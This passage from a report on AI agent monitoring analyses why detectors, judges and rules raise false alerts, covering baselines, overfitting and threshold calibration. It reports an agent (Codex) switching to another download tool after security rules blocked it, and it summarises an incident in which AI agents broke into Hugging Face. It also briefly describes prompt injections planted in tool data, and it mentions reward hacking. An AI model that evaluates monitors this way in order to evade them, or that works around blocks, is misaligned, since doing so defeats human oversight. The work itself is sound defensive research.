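They also used a language model as a judge to screen the traces they had generated, but it misclassified the hard negatives. They concluded that the judge was an unreliable verifier of security labels and checked 1,200 traces by hand. A supervised detector trained on the judge's labels would learn its mistakes about the sessions that are hardest to tell apart.

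### Rules that react to change

Fixed rules can make the same error without computing any score. Whoever writes a rule picks a sign of danger that is easy to check, such as a changed record, and the rule fires whenever that sign appears, even when there is no danger.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this for commit guards. The data an agent reads may change while it plans what to write. A commit guard is a rule that checks for such changes at the moment of writing and blocks the write if it finds one. A false positive here blocks a task instead of taking up an analyst's time.

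In their example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, after reading that the snapshot has passed validation. Three things might happen before it does so, and three guards respond differently:

| Change before the write | Guard on any change in the system | Guard on the record's version | Guard on the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
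| An audit field in the record changes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The guard on the safety conditions checks only the facts that matter, such as whether validation has passed and whether the snapshot is already live.

Zheng and colleagues ran sixteen such operations on a real database and scripted the changes to land between the agent's read and its write. Each guard faced 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless. The guard on any change blocked the agent's write in all of them, the version guard in 80%, and the conditions guard in none. All three prevented every unsafe write in the main test, while 45.5% of writes with no guard were unsafe. Across all attempts, 29.0% ended safely and successfully with the guard on any change, 38.1% with the version guard,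 and 74.4% with the conditions guard. Because the researchers chose which changes to inject, these figures can be used to compare the guards but not to estimate how often a working system would block an agent.

This would happen with the shop's refunds. While the agent prepares to refund the kettle, a colleague might add a note to the order, which changes the order's version but not the customer's right to a refund. Or the colleague might issue the refund, in which case the agent must not issue another. A guard that checks whether order 90312 already has a refund would correctly allow the agent's refund in the first case and block it in the second.

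But somebody has to work out what makes each action safe and write those conditions, which is a larger burden than running the check. The check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, against 0.10 for the version guard. The guard also depends on the list of conditions being complete. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards outside the declared conditions, the conditions guard missed all five.

The same trade-off may explain another result for rule-like monitors. In their review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues report that formal monitors, which check recorded traces against precisely stated properties, catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of benign runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 6.5% of such a monitor's alerts would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

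### Judging purpose instead of rarity

The obvious alternative is to judge an action by whether it serves the user's request, rather than by whether it is rare. This would distinguish the two export sessions, since only one manager asked for an email to the survey firm.

Shavit's plan check compares an agent's calls with a plan that a language model derives from the user's request. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups, so when the agent follows an instruction planted in the event's description to send an email, the check blocks the call.

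A plan written in advance omits steps that honest work turns out to need, or fixes an order that the agent has no reason to follow. The strictest version flagged 40% of harmless tasks, and the rules about order caused the most false alerts. Shavit reduced these alerts by considering what a call can do. Of the benchmark's 69 tools, 44 only look up the user's own data, and an odd lookup harms nobody until the agent writes or sends something. Exempting those 44 tools did not change how often attacks succeeded at the harmful step. When the order rules were dropped as well, the check blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. It still flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks in some way, usually with a milder response than a block.

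Shavit then passed the flagged calls to a reasoning model that could overrule the plan. The model cleared 22% to 25% of the harmless calls it received and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. So the review was safe in this test but left most of the false alerts in place. The test used replayed logs of GPT-4o and included no attacker who knew about the check.

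AlignmentCheck skips the plan and puts the question of purpose directly to a judge. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo as well as AgentDrift:

| Model used as judge | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
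| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, the two judges rank traces almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934, but Llama raises about nine false alerts for each true one and Claude about two. Both judges use the same prompt, so the difference comes from how readily each model flags a step. On AgentDrift, however, Claude has the higher false positive rate. An organisation therefore cannot choose a judge by its results on one benchmark, or assume that the stronger model will raise fewer false alerts.

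Claude's precision of 0.320 is the best of the four, but its interval is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591, because the FPR of 3.8% reflects only about 15 false positives in 392 traces. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, which may have inflated both judges' results on that benchmark. AgentDrift's many hard negatives may partly explain Claude's poor result there, but Abbasi and colleagues do not break down the judges' errors by trace type.

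Some of the alerts came from refusals. Claude, as the judge, refused to answer 174 times on AgentDojo, and AlignmentCheck's released code flags a step whenever it cannot parse the judge's reply. Leaving the refusals out lowers Claude's FPR from 3.8% to 2.8%. Treating a refusal as an alert still has some basis. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a safety-trained model used to audit full traces refused in 14 unsafe runs and two safe ones. Refusals are more likely to cause false alerts at organisations whose ordinary work looks alarming, such as a security company whose agents routinely handle malware. These organisations could log refusals separately and send those sessions to a second model.

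A judge can also flag a legitimate action because it cannot read the reason for it. AlignmentCheck's judge received the request, the tool names and the arguments, but no tool results. This keeps planted instructions away from the judge, and Shavit withheld tool results from the reviewing model for the same reason. But tool results also contain the reasons for many legitimate actions. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the order record has a note from the warehouse: "arrived late, refund the delivery fee". The agent refunds €5. A judge that cannot read the note receives only a question about a parcel and a refund the customer did not request. Such notes may be common, since Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite the AgentDyn benchmark for the observation that most third-party instructions in practice are benign and helpful. A judge that could read tool results would clear the refund, but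 an attacker could then plant instructions for the judge in those results.

Withholding tool results from a judge helps avoid false alerts when attacks fail, because a judge that sees only actions has less reason to flag an agent that read an attack and ignored it. On 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the planted instruction did not achieve its goal, the Llama judge flagged 21.2% and the Claude judge 6.3%. A text classifier trained on AgentDojo, which reads the planted text, flagged 30.8%.

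A judge that can't see tool results must infer an action's purpose from tool names and arguments. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name on AgentDrift, the Llama judge's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A company whose internal tools have names such as `job_17` could expect a similar drop unless it supplies descriptions.

Judges also define the fault differently. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, in which an AI system games a measure of success instead of doing the task. It has its judge estimate how likely it is that "the user would want you to flag this". This definition is sensible, but the judge has to guess a stranger's wishes from a transcript. One developer might want an alert for every deleted test, while another might have already decided to drop the test and would consider the alert noise.

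The rule that turns a judge's suspicions into an alert can also fail when the agent's tasks change. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a criterion that flags a trace as suspicion accumulates. The numbers are small, but the criterion added eight detections and one false positive on one set of tasks, and two detections and five false positives on another.

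A judge can also clear a session that deserved an alert, because it checks whether the agent is serving the user and not whether the user should be trusted. If a dismissed employee still has a login and asks for the quarter's orders, the export does what the user requested. An unusual hour or an unfamiliar pattern of requests might reveal the problem, so a company that checked only the purpose of actions and ignored their rarity would miss some real cases as well as avoiding false alerts.

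Reading every session for its purpose costs money too. After the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI systems to go through about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on this and still doubted whether its AI assistants were reporting accurately. A six-call refund costs far less to read, but a shop has many of them. *Efficient Auditing* tested a gate that calls the judge only when something in the trace triggers it. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the gate cut the text processed by 82% and 86% and detected the same harmful actions.

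## Baselines that do not represent the agent's real work

The café owner's session scored high because it was far from the shop's ordinary work. An ordinary session can score just as high if the organisation built its baseline from records that don't represent the agent's normal work, even though the score is calculated correctly.

A baseline is a sample, and it can be unrepresentative from the start because it is too small, covers the wrong weeks, or comes from tests, other agents or people rather than the agent's real work. A baseline that was representative at first but became outdated when the work changed has a different fault.

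### Too few sessions

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises organisations to collect two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, and warns that detectors with too little history raise false alerts. The guidance concerns cost measures, such as tokens used per session. AWS gives no measurements to support it, but simple probability shows why a short history is risky.

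If the shop records 100 harmless sessions and sets its threshold just above their highest score, some later harmless sessions will still raise alerts. The chance that the true FPR exceeds x is (1 − x)^100, which is the chance that all 100 sessions fall outside the top-scoring share x of harmless work. There is therefore a 20% chance that the FPR exceeds 1.6%, the highest rate at which half the shop's alerts would be real at 2% prevalence. With 300 sessions, the chance falls below 1%. At 0.1% prevalence, where the limit is 0.08%, the shop would need about 3,700 sessions to be 95% sure of meeting it. An agent that handles ten sessions a day would take about a year to produce them.

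The formula assumes that sessions are independent. A thousand sessions from one Monday may all reflect the same broken-down delivery van, so they represent normal work less well than a thousand spread over a month. But the organisation has no working anomaly detector until collection ends, so collecting for longer means waiting longer for one.

### How much of the work is still unseen

An agent with varied work needs more recorded sessions than one that only tracks parcels. The Good–Turing estimate shows from the log itself how much is still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If N₁ patterns occur exactly once in N sessions, then

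chance that the next session shows an unseen pattern ≈ N₁ / N

A pattern can be any feature that the monitor compares, such as the order of the tools in a session. Suppose the shop has logged 10,000 sessions, and 300 orderings occurred only once. The estimate is 300/10,000, or 3%. If we remove one session at random from the log, its ordering is missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurred once, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 sessions. The next customer's session is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its ordering is new is about 3%.

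If the monitor flags every unseen ordering, its FPR from novelty alone is about 3%. Per 1,000 sessions, it would raise about 29 false alerts and, if recall is still 80%, 16 true ones. A detector that measures how far an ordering is from familiar ones may raise fewer false alerts, because an unseen ordering can still be close to a familiar one.

More data solves the problem for an agent with few kinds of task, because patterns seen once soon recur and few new ones appear. An agent with open-ended tasks keeps producing new patterns. Twelve tools allow almost three million sequences of six calls, and a coding agent that writes its own commands has no fixed list of commands. In ordinary text, the number of different words grows roughly as a power of the text's length. If the number of different orderings at the shop grew in the same way, with a power of, say, 0.8, then ten times as many sessions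 would reduce the 3% only to 1.9%, and reaching 1.6% would take about 230,000 sessions.

Less detailed patterns repeat sooner. If the monitor records which tools a session used but not their order, twelve tools allow at most 4,095 patterns. The shop would get fewer false alerts about new patterns, but the monitor could no longer detect a refund that came before the policy check.

Longer sessions are more likely to contain a novel call, just as they are more likely to contain other per-call errors. If each call independently has a 0.5% chance of showing an unseen combination of tool and arguments, 3% of six-call sessions and 23% of 51-call sessions contain at least one.

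### Work that comes once a month or once a year

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the kind of work the log samples. A log from July can have almost no patterns that occur only once and still contain nothing about Christmas returns.

If a job runs at regular intervals and the collection starts on a random day, the chance of recording the job at least once is the length of the collection divided by the interval:

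| Job | Two weeks | Four weeks | Thirteen weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Quarterly | 15% | 31% | 100% |
| Yearly | 4% | 8% | 25% |

Data collected for as long as AWS recommends would therefore cover the shop's weekly pattern but probably miss the quarterly accounts. AWS also recommends its CloudWatch service, whose anomaly bands adapt to seasons and trends, but no method can learn a cycle that is missing from its data. Recording a job once may not be enough either, because a single quarterly export looks the same in the log as a one-off export.

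Seasonal work also produces false alerts in batches. If a company runs fifty agents and all of them close their books on the last day of the quarter, analysts may get fifty alerts that evening and none for the next three months. The monitor's average false positive rate over the year would barely show this.

Security teams already have the same difficulty with people. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites an authorised healthcare user who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that flags logins after a long absence will raise a false alert when this user returns to work.

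Instead of waiting a year, the agent's owner can list the tasks the agent does on a schedule. The shop could set the monitor to treat one `export_orders` call from the manager in the first three days of each quarter as normal. Somebody has to keep this schedule correct, and an attacker who learns it can time a theft to match.

### Tests in place of real traffic

A new agent has no production log, so its developers may build the baseline from test runs. Suppose the shop's developers write 40 test conversations and run each one 25 times. Every ordering of tools in the baseline then appears many times, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new ordering is close to zero. That estimate applies to further test runs, but the first real customer might ask about two orders at once, mistype an email address and change her mind about the refund. Tools in a test environment may also answer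 faster than real ones, so even a routine session can have unfamiliar timing.

Borrowed data can fail in the same way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen supervised classifiers that screen each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. The harmless examples in their training data serve as a baseline. Liu tested the classifiers on 7,504 harmless pieces of ordinary text from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages, and then on harmless tool results.

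To get results that were certain to be harmless, Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls that each benchmark supplies for its tasks and ran it with no language model and no attack. AgentDojo yielded 339 results from 97 tasks. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, and yielded 1,533 results from 675 tasks. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its results. These are the false-positive rates of five detectors at their default thresholds:

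| Supervised detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo results | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A company that tested ProtectAI v2 on web pages would have expected very few false alerts, because it flagged only 0.5% of them. On AgentDojo, it would have stopped more than two thirds of the tasks. That is about what independent errors would produce, since a 30.1% error rate per result and an average of 3.5 results per task give 1 − 0.699^3.5, or 71%.

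The flagged results contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. The text's layout seems to be part of the cause. Tool results arrive as records with field names. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false positive rate on a related set of AgentDojo results fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the text's source. Labelling the τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

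With its threshold raised so that it flags only 1% of harmless AgentDojo results, ProtectAI v2 catches only 0.5% of the results that contain prompt injections.

Horizon-Labs trained its detector on agent-style inputs, and the detector raised almost no false alerts on either benchmark. This is consistent with the idea that training data should resemble the real work, but two other detectors don't fit the pattern. Prompt Guard 2 did about as well, although its documentation mentions no training on agent inputs, while Sheltron had such training and still flagged 10.6% of AgentDojo results. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on either benchmark. Both benchmarks are simulations, and Liu expects the absolute rates to differ on real tool results, which are messier. A company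 can easily repeat the test on its own agent's results, because it requires no attacks.

### A model trained mostly on attacks

A supervised detector can also have too few harmless examples of the right kind. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, describes a language model trained to read OpenTelemetry traces and classify them as benign, suspicious or malicious. Its 80,851 training examples included 35,026 synthetic traces, and the categories listed for those traces are all attacks or breaches of rules such as privacy law. Del Rosario then tested the model on 30 traces:

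| Traces | Classified malicious | Classified suspicious | Classified benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign | 10 | 5 | 0 |

One benign workflow queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. It classified a disk usage check as an attempt to exhaust resources, and a workflow that read a data file, calculated statistics and drew a chart as "tool chaining with harmful intent". It also classified a routine software pipeline that ran tests and deployed to a staging server as privilege escalation.

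According to Del Rosario, the training data contained so few benign workflows that the model learned to treat any sequence of several steps as a possible threat. Del Rosario tested whether instructions could correct this by changing the prompt to explain that most business workflows are benign and to include a harmless example that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. The error rates stayed exactly the same with the new prompt.

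The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the training data concerned attacks, which conflicts with the 18% share made up of general helpfulness examples. Harmless agent workflows could still have been very scarce, because those examples are not agent workflows. The last round of training may also have contributed to the false alerts. It ran for 500 steps on just 30 adversarial examples, so the model would have seen each one more than 130 times if the batch size stayed at eight. Memorising training examples can also cause false alerts. Del Rosario did not test an earlier version of the model on the 30 traces or train one on balanced data.

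The test also included only 15 benign traces. The model flagged 10 of them, so the true FPR could be between about 40% and 85%. It flagged benign traces slightly more often than malicious ones, so its alerts did not help identify malicious traces in this test. Del Rosario proposes retraining on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces, with a target FPR of 30% to 50% and recall of 75% to 85%. If 2% of traces were malicious, a retrained model that met these targets would still have a precision of only 3% to 5.5%.

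### One baseline for several agents

A pooled baseline can hide one agent's odd behaviour and make another agent's normal behaviour look odd. Suppose the shop keeps one baseline for 9,500 sessions by its support agent and 500 by its warehouse agent. Support sessions average 6 calls, with a standard deviation of 2, while warehouse sessions average 40, with a standard deviation of 5. The pooled mean is 7.7 calls. The pooled standard deviation, which includes the gap between the two agents' averages, is also about 7.7.

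With the threshold at 4 standard deviations, the monitor flags sessions of about 39 calls or more, which include roughly 60% of the warehouse agent's normal sessions. The café owner's 14-call session was 4 standard deviations from the support agent's own mean but is only 0.8 from the pooled mean, so it passes. A hijack that added eight calls to a support session would also pass. The overall FPR is about 3%, which may look tolerable unless someone calculates it separately for each agent.

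Companies that run security for many clients face the same problem on a larger scale. An MSSP Alert article about a product from the security company Exabeam reports that each customer's agents behave differently and that generic thresholds create noise. Exabeam has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells baselines for individual agents, but the arithmetic supports it.

Separate baselines would fix the warehouse alerts but leave every new agent with too few sessions. A compromise is to start with the average of agents that do the same job and give the new agent's own data more weight as they accumulate. After n sessions, the estimate could be

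(n × own mean + k × group mean) / (n + k)

If k is 100, the agent's own sessions make up 50% of the estimate after 100 sessions and 75% after 300. The organisation must choose k and decide which jobs are the same, and grouping jobs wrongly brings the false alerts back.

### Baselines made for people

Many organisations had years of data on their employees before they had any agents, so their monitors may compare agents with a baseline of employee behaviour. An Exabeam security executive points out in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that an employee who is active at 3 a.m. may deserve a look, but an agent may legitimately work at any hour and contact dozens of services within seconds. If a clerk opens an average of 40 orders a day with a standard deviation of 10, an agent that opens 900 a day is 86 standard deviations above the clerk's mean, and the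 monitor will flag it every day.

Agents often use an employee's account, so the log records their actions as the employee's. This makes it harder to see that a baseline does not represent the agent's work. Running the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, makes its actions easier to separate from the employee's, but someone has to set up and maintain that environment.

Fixed rules have the same weakness when the people who wrote them assumed that only attackers would do certain things. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, examines a week of June 2026 data on coding agents that triggered the company's rules on Windows computers. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site with `certutil`, a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads. After the rules blocked several attempts,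 Codex switched to `bitsadmin`, another such utility, and a different rule blocked that too. Trying one tool after another used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

More than half of the blocking hits, counted by affected machines, involved access to credentials. Sophos considers many of its examples harmless in context, but it wants some of these rules to keep firing because the actions are risky whoever performs them. The data cover one week and include the share of hits by category but no error rates.

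Intezer, a security company that sells automated alert triage, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers (Fishbein, 2026, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*). About 73,000 of them were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of those as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a detection written before AI agents existed. Another 5.8% were real risks, such as agents running with their permission prompts turned off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. None of the real attacks was a compromise caused by a customer's own agent.

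These data come from a vendor, and the 94.1% is the share of alerts that were false, not the false positive rate. The "AI-related" category also covers more than agents, including the installer for Anthropic's desktop app and phishing emails that use the names of AI companies. The detections were general security rules, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a detector that has learned one agent's normal behaviour would raise false alerts.

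One detection at one customer produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict. It was set off by a coding agent preparing its working environment. Correcting that one rule would have helped more than rebuilding every baseline. Automated triage escalated 5.4% of the AI-related alerts to an analyst and closed 81.7%, which a company without such triage would have to review itself.

Security professionals differ widely in how well they think their organisations know their agents' normal behaviour. In a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, 46% considered their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing it. Help Net Security reports that about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective, so few chose a middle answer. The survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline, according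 to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

These too are vendor data, and they record opinions about effectiveness, not false alerts. About 72% of respondents considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people. That is hard to reconcile with only about half having baselines for AI agents, while 76% had them for user sign-ins. The obstacles to wider use of baselines that respondents named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. An Abnormal AI executive told IT Brew that organisations often lack a full inventory of their agents, in which case they cannot know which agents' behaviour a baseline should describe.

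### Attacks inside the baseline

A baseline can also include attacks that nobody noticed during the collection period. These mainly cause missed attacks later. A one-class detector treats everything in its baseline as normal, so a later attack of the same kind scores lower than it should. The recorded attacks also widen the range of behaviour the detector accepts.

The shop's refunds average €30 per session, with a standard deviation of €20, so a monitor that checks only refunds and uses a threshold of 4 standard deviations above the mean raises an alert at €110. Suppose 1% of the recorded sessions were thefts of €500 each. The mean rises to about €35 and the standard deviation to about €51, which raises the threshold to about €238. A new theft of €200 no longer raises an alert, and neither does the café owner's legitimate refund of €190. The monitor therefore raises fewer false alerts with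 the contaminated baseline than with the clean one. A threshold set at the score that 1% of past sessions exceeded would also rise, because the thefts would make up that entire 1%.

Attacks can cause false alerts if they make up so much of the log that they pull the baseline away from normal work, making harmless sessions look abnormal. A supervised detector can also raise false alerts if harmless sessions in its training data are labelled harmful, whereas attacks labelled harmless lead it to miss similar attacks.

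Cleaning a baseline can itself cause false alerts. The simplest method is to delete the highest-scoring 1% of recorded sessions before calculating the baseline. This may remove sessions involving theft, but it also removes sessions in which honest customers made unusual requests, so the monitor will flag similar requests more readily. Checking the sessions before deleting them avoids this. If there are 10,000 sessions, an analyst who checks 12 an hour would need a little over eight hours to review the top 100.

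## Detectors that overfit their training logs

A monitor can raise false alerts because its detector overfits, meaning it follows the recorded sessions too closely, even when the baseline comes from the right agent, the right months and plenty of sessions. A one-class detector overfits when it sets the boundary of normal behaviour so close to the logged sessions that a new session of the same kind scores as anomalous. For example, it may have learned an exact order of calls that the next harmless session need not repeat. A supervised detector overfits when it relies on details that separate harmful from harmless traces only in its training data.

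### Longer patterns leave more normal work unseen

Suppose the shop's monitor saves every run of w consecutive calls in its training log and later flags any run it hasn't saved. Twelve tools allow 12² = 144 pairs, 12³ = 1,728 triples and 12⁶ = 2,985,984 runs of six. Ten thousand six-call sessions contain 50,000 pairs, enough to include even rare ones, but only 10,000 runs of six. Most of the three million possible runs of six would never occur in legitimate use, so the share missing from the log is not the false-positive rate. But any run that contains an unseen shorter run is also unseen. In sessions long enough to contain the longer runs, increasing w can therefore add false alerts but cannot remove any.

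A customer complains that a parcel is late, and the agent calls `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_order`, `track_parcel`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Each neighbouring pair of calls is in the log, because some customers ask where a parcel is and others ask what the shop does about delays. If no logged session has a refund after tracking, a monitor that stores pairs of calls passes this session, but one that stores runs of six calls flags it.

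Security researchers met this problem with system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) presented evidence that short sequences of these calls distinguish normal from abnormal runs of several Unix programs. Stide, the detector that grew out of this work, is one-class, like the shop's monitor. It stores every sequence of a fixed length from normal logs and checks whether new sequences exactly match a stored one.

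Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured what the length does to false alerts. They built a baseline from 21 days of normal logs of `named`, a program that looks up internet addresses, and tested it on 12 other days of normal logs:

| Window length | Sequences stored | False alerts a day, exact match | False alerts a day, lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 0 | 0 |
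| 4 | 516 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 958 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2,440 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 7,360 | 135 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 48,900 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

At length 32, exact matching flagged only 0.6% of calls, but the program makes so many calls that this comes to more than one alert a minute. Some of the increase over length six is duplication, since a single unfamiliar call can cause mismatches in up to 32 successive windows. Even if every incident caused 32 alerts, there would be at least 48 incidents a day at length 32, compared with at most nine at length six.

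The last column comes from a looser method. For each call, a lookahead-pairs detector records separately which calls have appeared one place earlier, two places earlier and so on. A sequence passes if every pair in it has been recorded, even if the whole sequence is new. At length six, this baseline accepts about 9.4 million sequences instead of 958. That gives an attacker more ways to assemble a malicious sequence from recorded pairs, although Inoue and Somayaji cite earlier experiments in which the two methods detected attacks about equally well at lengths of six to ten.

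When exact matching used only ten randomly chosen positions out of the 32 in the window, it raised about 16 false alerts a day instead of 1,534. On the one real exploit in the comparison, it still signalled a similar number of anomalies.

These numbers are for one program. At the same window length, the false-alert rate per call was tens of times higher for a mail server than for a screen lock. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter had compared several ways of modelling normal sequences in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* and found the same wide variation between programs. A window length that suits the support agent may therefore overwhelm the analysts with false alerts if the shop uses it for a coding agent.

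### Why short patterns miss some attacks

If the shop stored only pairs of calls, its detector would raise few false alerts but miss some attacks. In early experiments, stide needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack, and *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) explains why.

Tan and Maxion defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the normal logs, although every shorter part of it does. Stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence. They examined eleven attack traces from a mail program. Ten contained a pair of calls that never occurred in the normal logs, so a window of two would have caught them. The shortest foreign sequence in the eleventh was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The window length of six therefore comes from one trace, and another data set could need a longer or shorter window.

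The shop cannot find the right sequence length from normal logs alone, because by definition they contain no foreign sequences. Attack recordings may not be enough either. Tan and Maxion could not tell whether the six-call sequence came from the attack or was harmless behaviour missing from the training log. If it was harmless, other researchers adopted a length that was based on a false alert.

Tan and Maxion also wrote that a longer window than necessary uses more computing power but does not reduce accuracy. Their experiments concerned detection, however, and in the `named` logs a longer window greatly increases false alerts. A practical choice for the shop is the longest window that, when tested on new harmless sessions, produces no more false alerts than its analysts can handle.

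### Why a threshold from training scores raises too many alerts

Those sessions must be fresh because an overfitted detector looks good on its own training log. Stide is the extreme case because it stores every sequence in its training log, so it raises no alerts on that log at any window length. An operator who chose a 32-call window on that basis would get 1,534 alerts a day from `named`.

Numerical scores have the same bias. When a monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance, it estimates the means, spreads and correlations of its features from the training sessions. Each of those sessions has pulled the estimates slightly towards itself, so it scores lower than an equally ordinary new session. With d features and n training sessions, the average squared distance is

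training sessions: d(n − 1)/n

new sessions: d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d − 2))

The second formula assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. Suppose the shop expands its baseline from three features to 30 and trains on 100 sessions. The average squared distance is 29.7 for the training sessions and 44.1 for new ones, although both come from the same kind of work. If the shop sets its threshold at the score that 5% of training sessions exceed, about 55% of new harmless sessions will raise alerts. With 1,000 training sessions, that share falls to about 7%.

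More features give a monitor more ways to detect an attack, but also more numbers to estimate. Thirty features have 435 pairwise correlations, and 100 sessions are too few to estimate them all precisely. Dropping features or training on more sessions reduces overfitting.

In a supervised detector, the same bias can reduce the number of alerts. If the threshold is based on the scores of training attacks that the detector has memorised, those scores are too high, and so is the threshold. This may partly explain why the neural network that Abbasi and colleagues tuned to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68% of new ones.

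### Calibrating on sessions the detector has not seen

The remedy is to set the threshold on harmless sessions that were not used to build the baseline. Split conformal calibration, a statistical method, gives an exact rule for doing this. Suppose the shop has 1,000 harmless sessions and will accept a false-positive rate of a = 5%.

1. Put 800 sessions in a training set and the other 200 in a calibration set. Keep all the calls of a session together, or the detector will have seen part of what it is later tested on.
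2. Build the baseline from the 800 training sessions only.
3. Score the n = 200 calibration sessions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191.
5. Set the threshold just above the 191st score, so that only a higher score raises an alert.

The rule works because nothing distinguishes a new harmless session from the 200 calibration sessions, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The session raises an alert only if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. If scores tie, the probability is lower.

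A low target false-alert rate, a, requires many calibration sessions. The rank cannot exceed the number of calibration sessions, n, so n must be at least 1/a − 1. The shop can tolerate a rate of 0.08% when 0.1% of sessions are harmful, so it needs at least 1,249 calibration sessions. With fewer, only a threshold that never raises an alert keeps the guarantee.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. Any one set may contain unusually many or few odd sessions. With 200 calibration sessions, the true false-positive rate of the resulting threshold will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. With 1,000, the range narrows to between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The (1 − x)^100 calculation for a threshold just above the highest of 100 scores is a special case of this. It too is valid only if those 100 sessions did not influence the baseline.

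The guarantee covers all harmless sessions together, so a monitor can meet a 5% target while flagging 2% of short sessions and most large deliveries. The shop could calibrate separately for short and long sessions, but each group would need enough calibration sessions of its own.

Calibration also does not improve the detector. In the example with 30 features and 100 training sessions, holding the false alert rate at 5% requires raising the distance threshold from 6.4 to 8.3, so the detector now misses any hijack that scores between those values. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, so the organisation still has to measure recall on attacks.

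All this assumes that old and new harmless sessions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Independent sessions meet this assumption if the work stays the same, but sessions from July and December probably don't, because returns after Christmas raise scores for weeks. A change to the agent or its tools also breaks the assumption, and the formula doesn't include a check for this.

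The people who run the monitor can also cause overfitting. If they look at which calibration sessions raised alerts and adjust the features until those alerts disappear, the calibration set becomes training data and its scores are again too low. They then need another set of untouched sessions. Every session they hold back leaves one fewer for the baseline, which matters most for a new agent with a short log.

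### Detectors that memorise tasks

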